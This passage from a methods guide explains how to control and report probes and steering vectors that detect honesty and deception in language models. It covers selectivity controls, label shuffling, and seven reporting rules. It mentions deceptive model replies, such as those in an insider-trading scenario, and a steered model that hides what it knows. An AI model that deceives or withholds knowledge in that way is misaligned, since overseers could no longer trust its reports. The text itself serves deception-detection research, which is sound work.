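A probe can score well by memorising. If the same 50 adjectives appear in the training and test sentences, a probe could learn a label for each adjective without finding anything that the marked ones have in common. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed giving each word a random label, keeping that label wherever the word appears, and training a second probe on the result. They call the difference between the two scores selectivity:

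selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

For this study, researchers could toss a coin for each pair to decide which word to label "marked". A probe with 95 percent accuracy on the real labels and 90 percent on the random ones would have a selectivity of only 5 points, so most of its accuracy could come from memorising the labels. Researchers should also test the probe on pairs left out of training, where memorised labels don't help and a probe trained on random labels should fall to about 50 percent.

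A probe can also predict the label from the scenario, for example if most of the deceptive replies come from a story about insider trading. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addresses a similar problem, in which a probe could predict the outcome from a token's position. Its control shuffles the real labels among examples at the same position, so that position stays exactly as predictive as before and nothing else predicts the label. The real probes' AUROCs exceeded those of the controls by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in another. A deception study could shuffle labels within each scenario.

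Selectivity is less reliable for comparing the two poles. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on random labels dropped substantially when the probes read a model with random weights instead of a trained one. Control accuracy therefore depends on the activations as well as on the probe. If "dishonest" has lower selectivity than "honest", the reason may be that the model makes rare words easier to tell apart, and so easier to memorise. Researchers should report task accuracy and control accuracy for each pole, not just the difference between them.

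### Rules for an existing "honesty" vector

Most people who use an honesty vector will not run this study. They can still describe what they have more accurately.

1. Name the vector after both of the conditions that produced it, for example "honest minus dishonest instructions". Without a neutral condition, nothing justifies naming it after one pole.

2. Publish the prompts, the source questions and the vector's length. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) compares vectors that all run from wrong answers to correct ones and finds that their direction changes with the choice of questions. Some also steered more strongly, but much of that difference disappeared when the researchers gave the vectors equal lengths.

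3. Build the vector from more than one prompt format and report the cosines between the versions. Braun tried seven formats and obtained vectors that pointed in clearly different directions but steered about equally well. Good steering is thus no evidence that someone has found *the* honesty direction.

4. Show how ordinary text scores, including text that discusses lying without being deceptive. If recipes score as high as honest answers, describe a high score as "no sign of deception".

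5. State the baseline in the same sentence as any claim about one pole, and give the result for a second baseline.

6. Check what else the vector contains. Its cosine with a good–bad direction is easy to compute. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) goes further by splitting a vector into parts, steering a model with each part on general instructions, and having a second model describe how the answers changed. A part that only makes the answers more polite shouldn't count as honesty.

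7. When steering, report the starting value and the effect in both directions, so that readers can recognise a floor effect. Then test whether the steered model discloses more of what it knows, as well as whether it lies less. A model that falls silent would pass the second test and fail the first.
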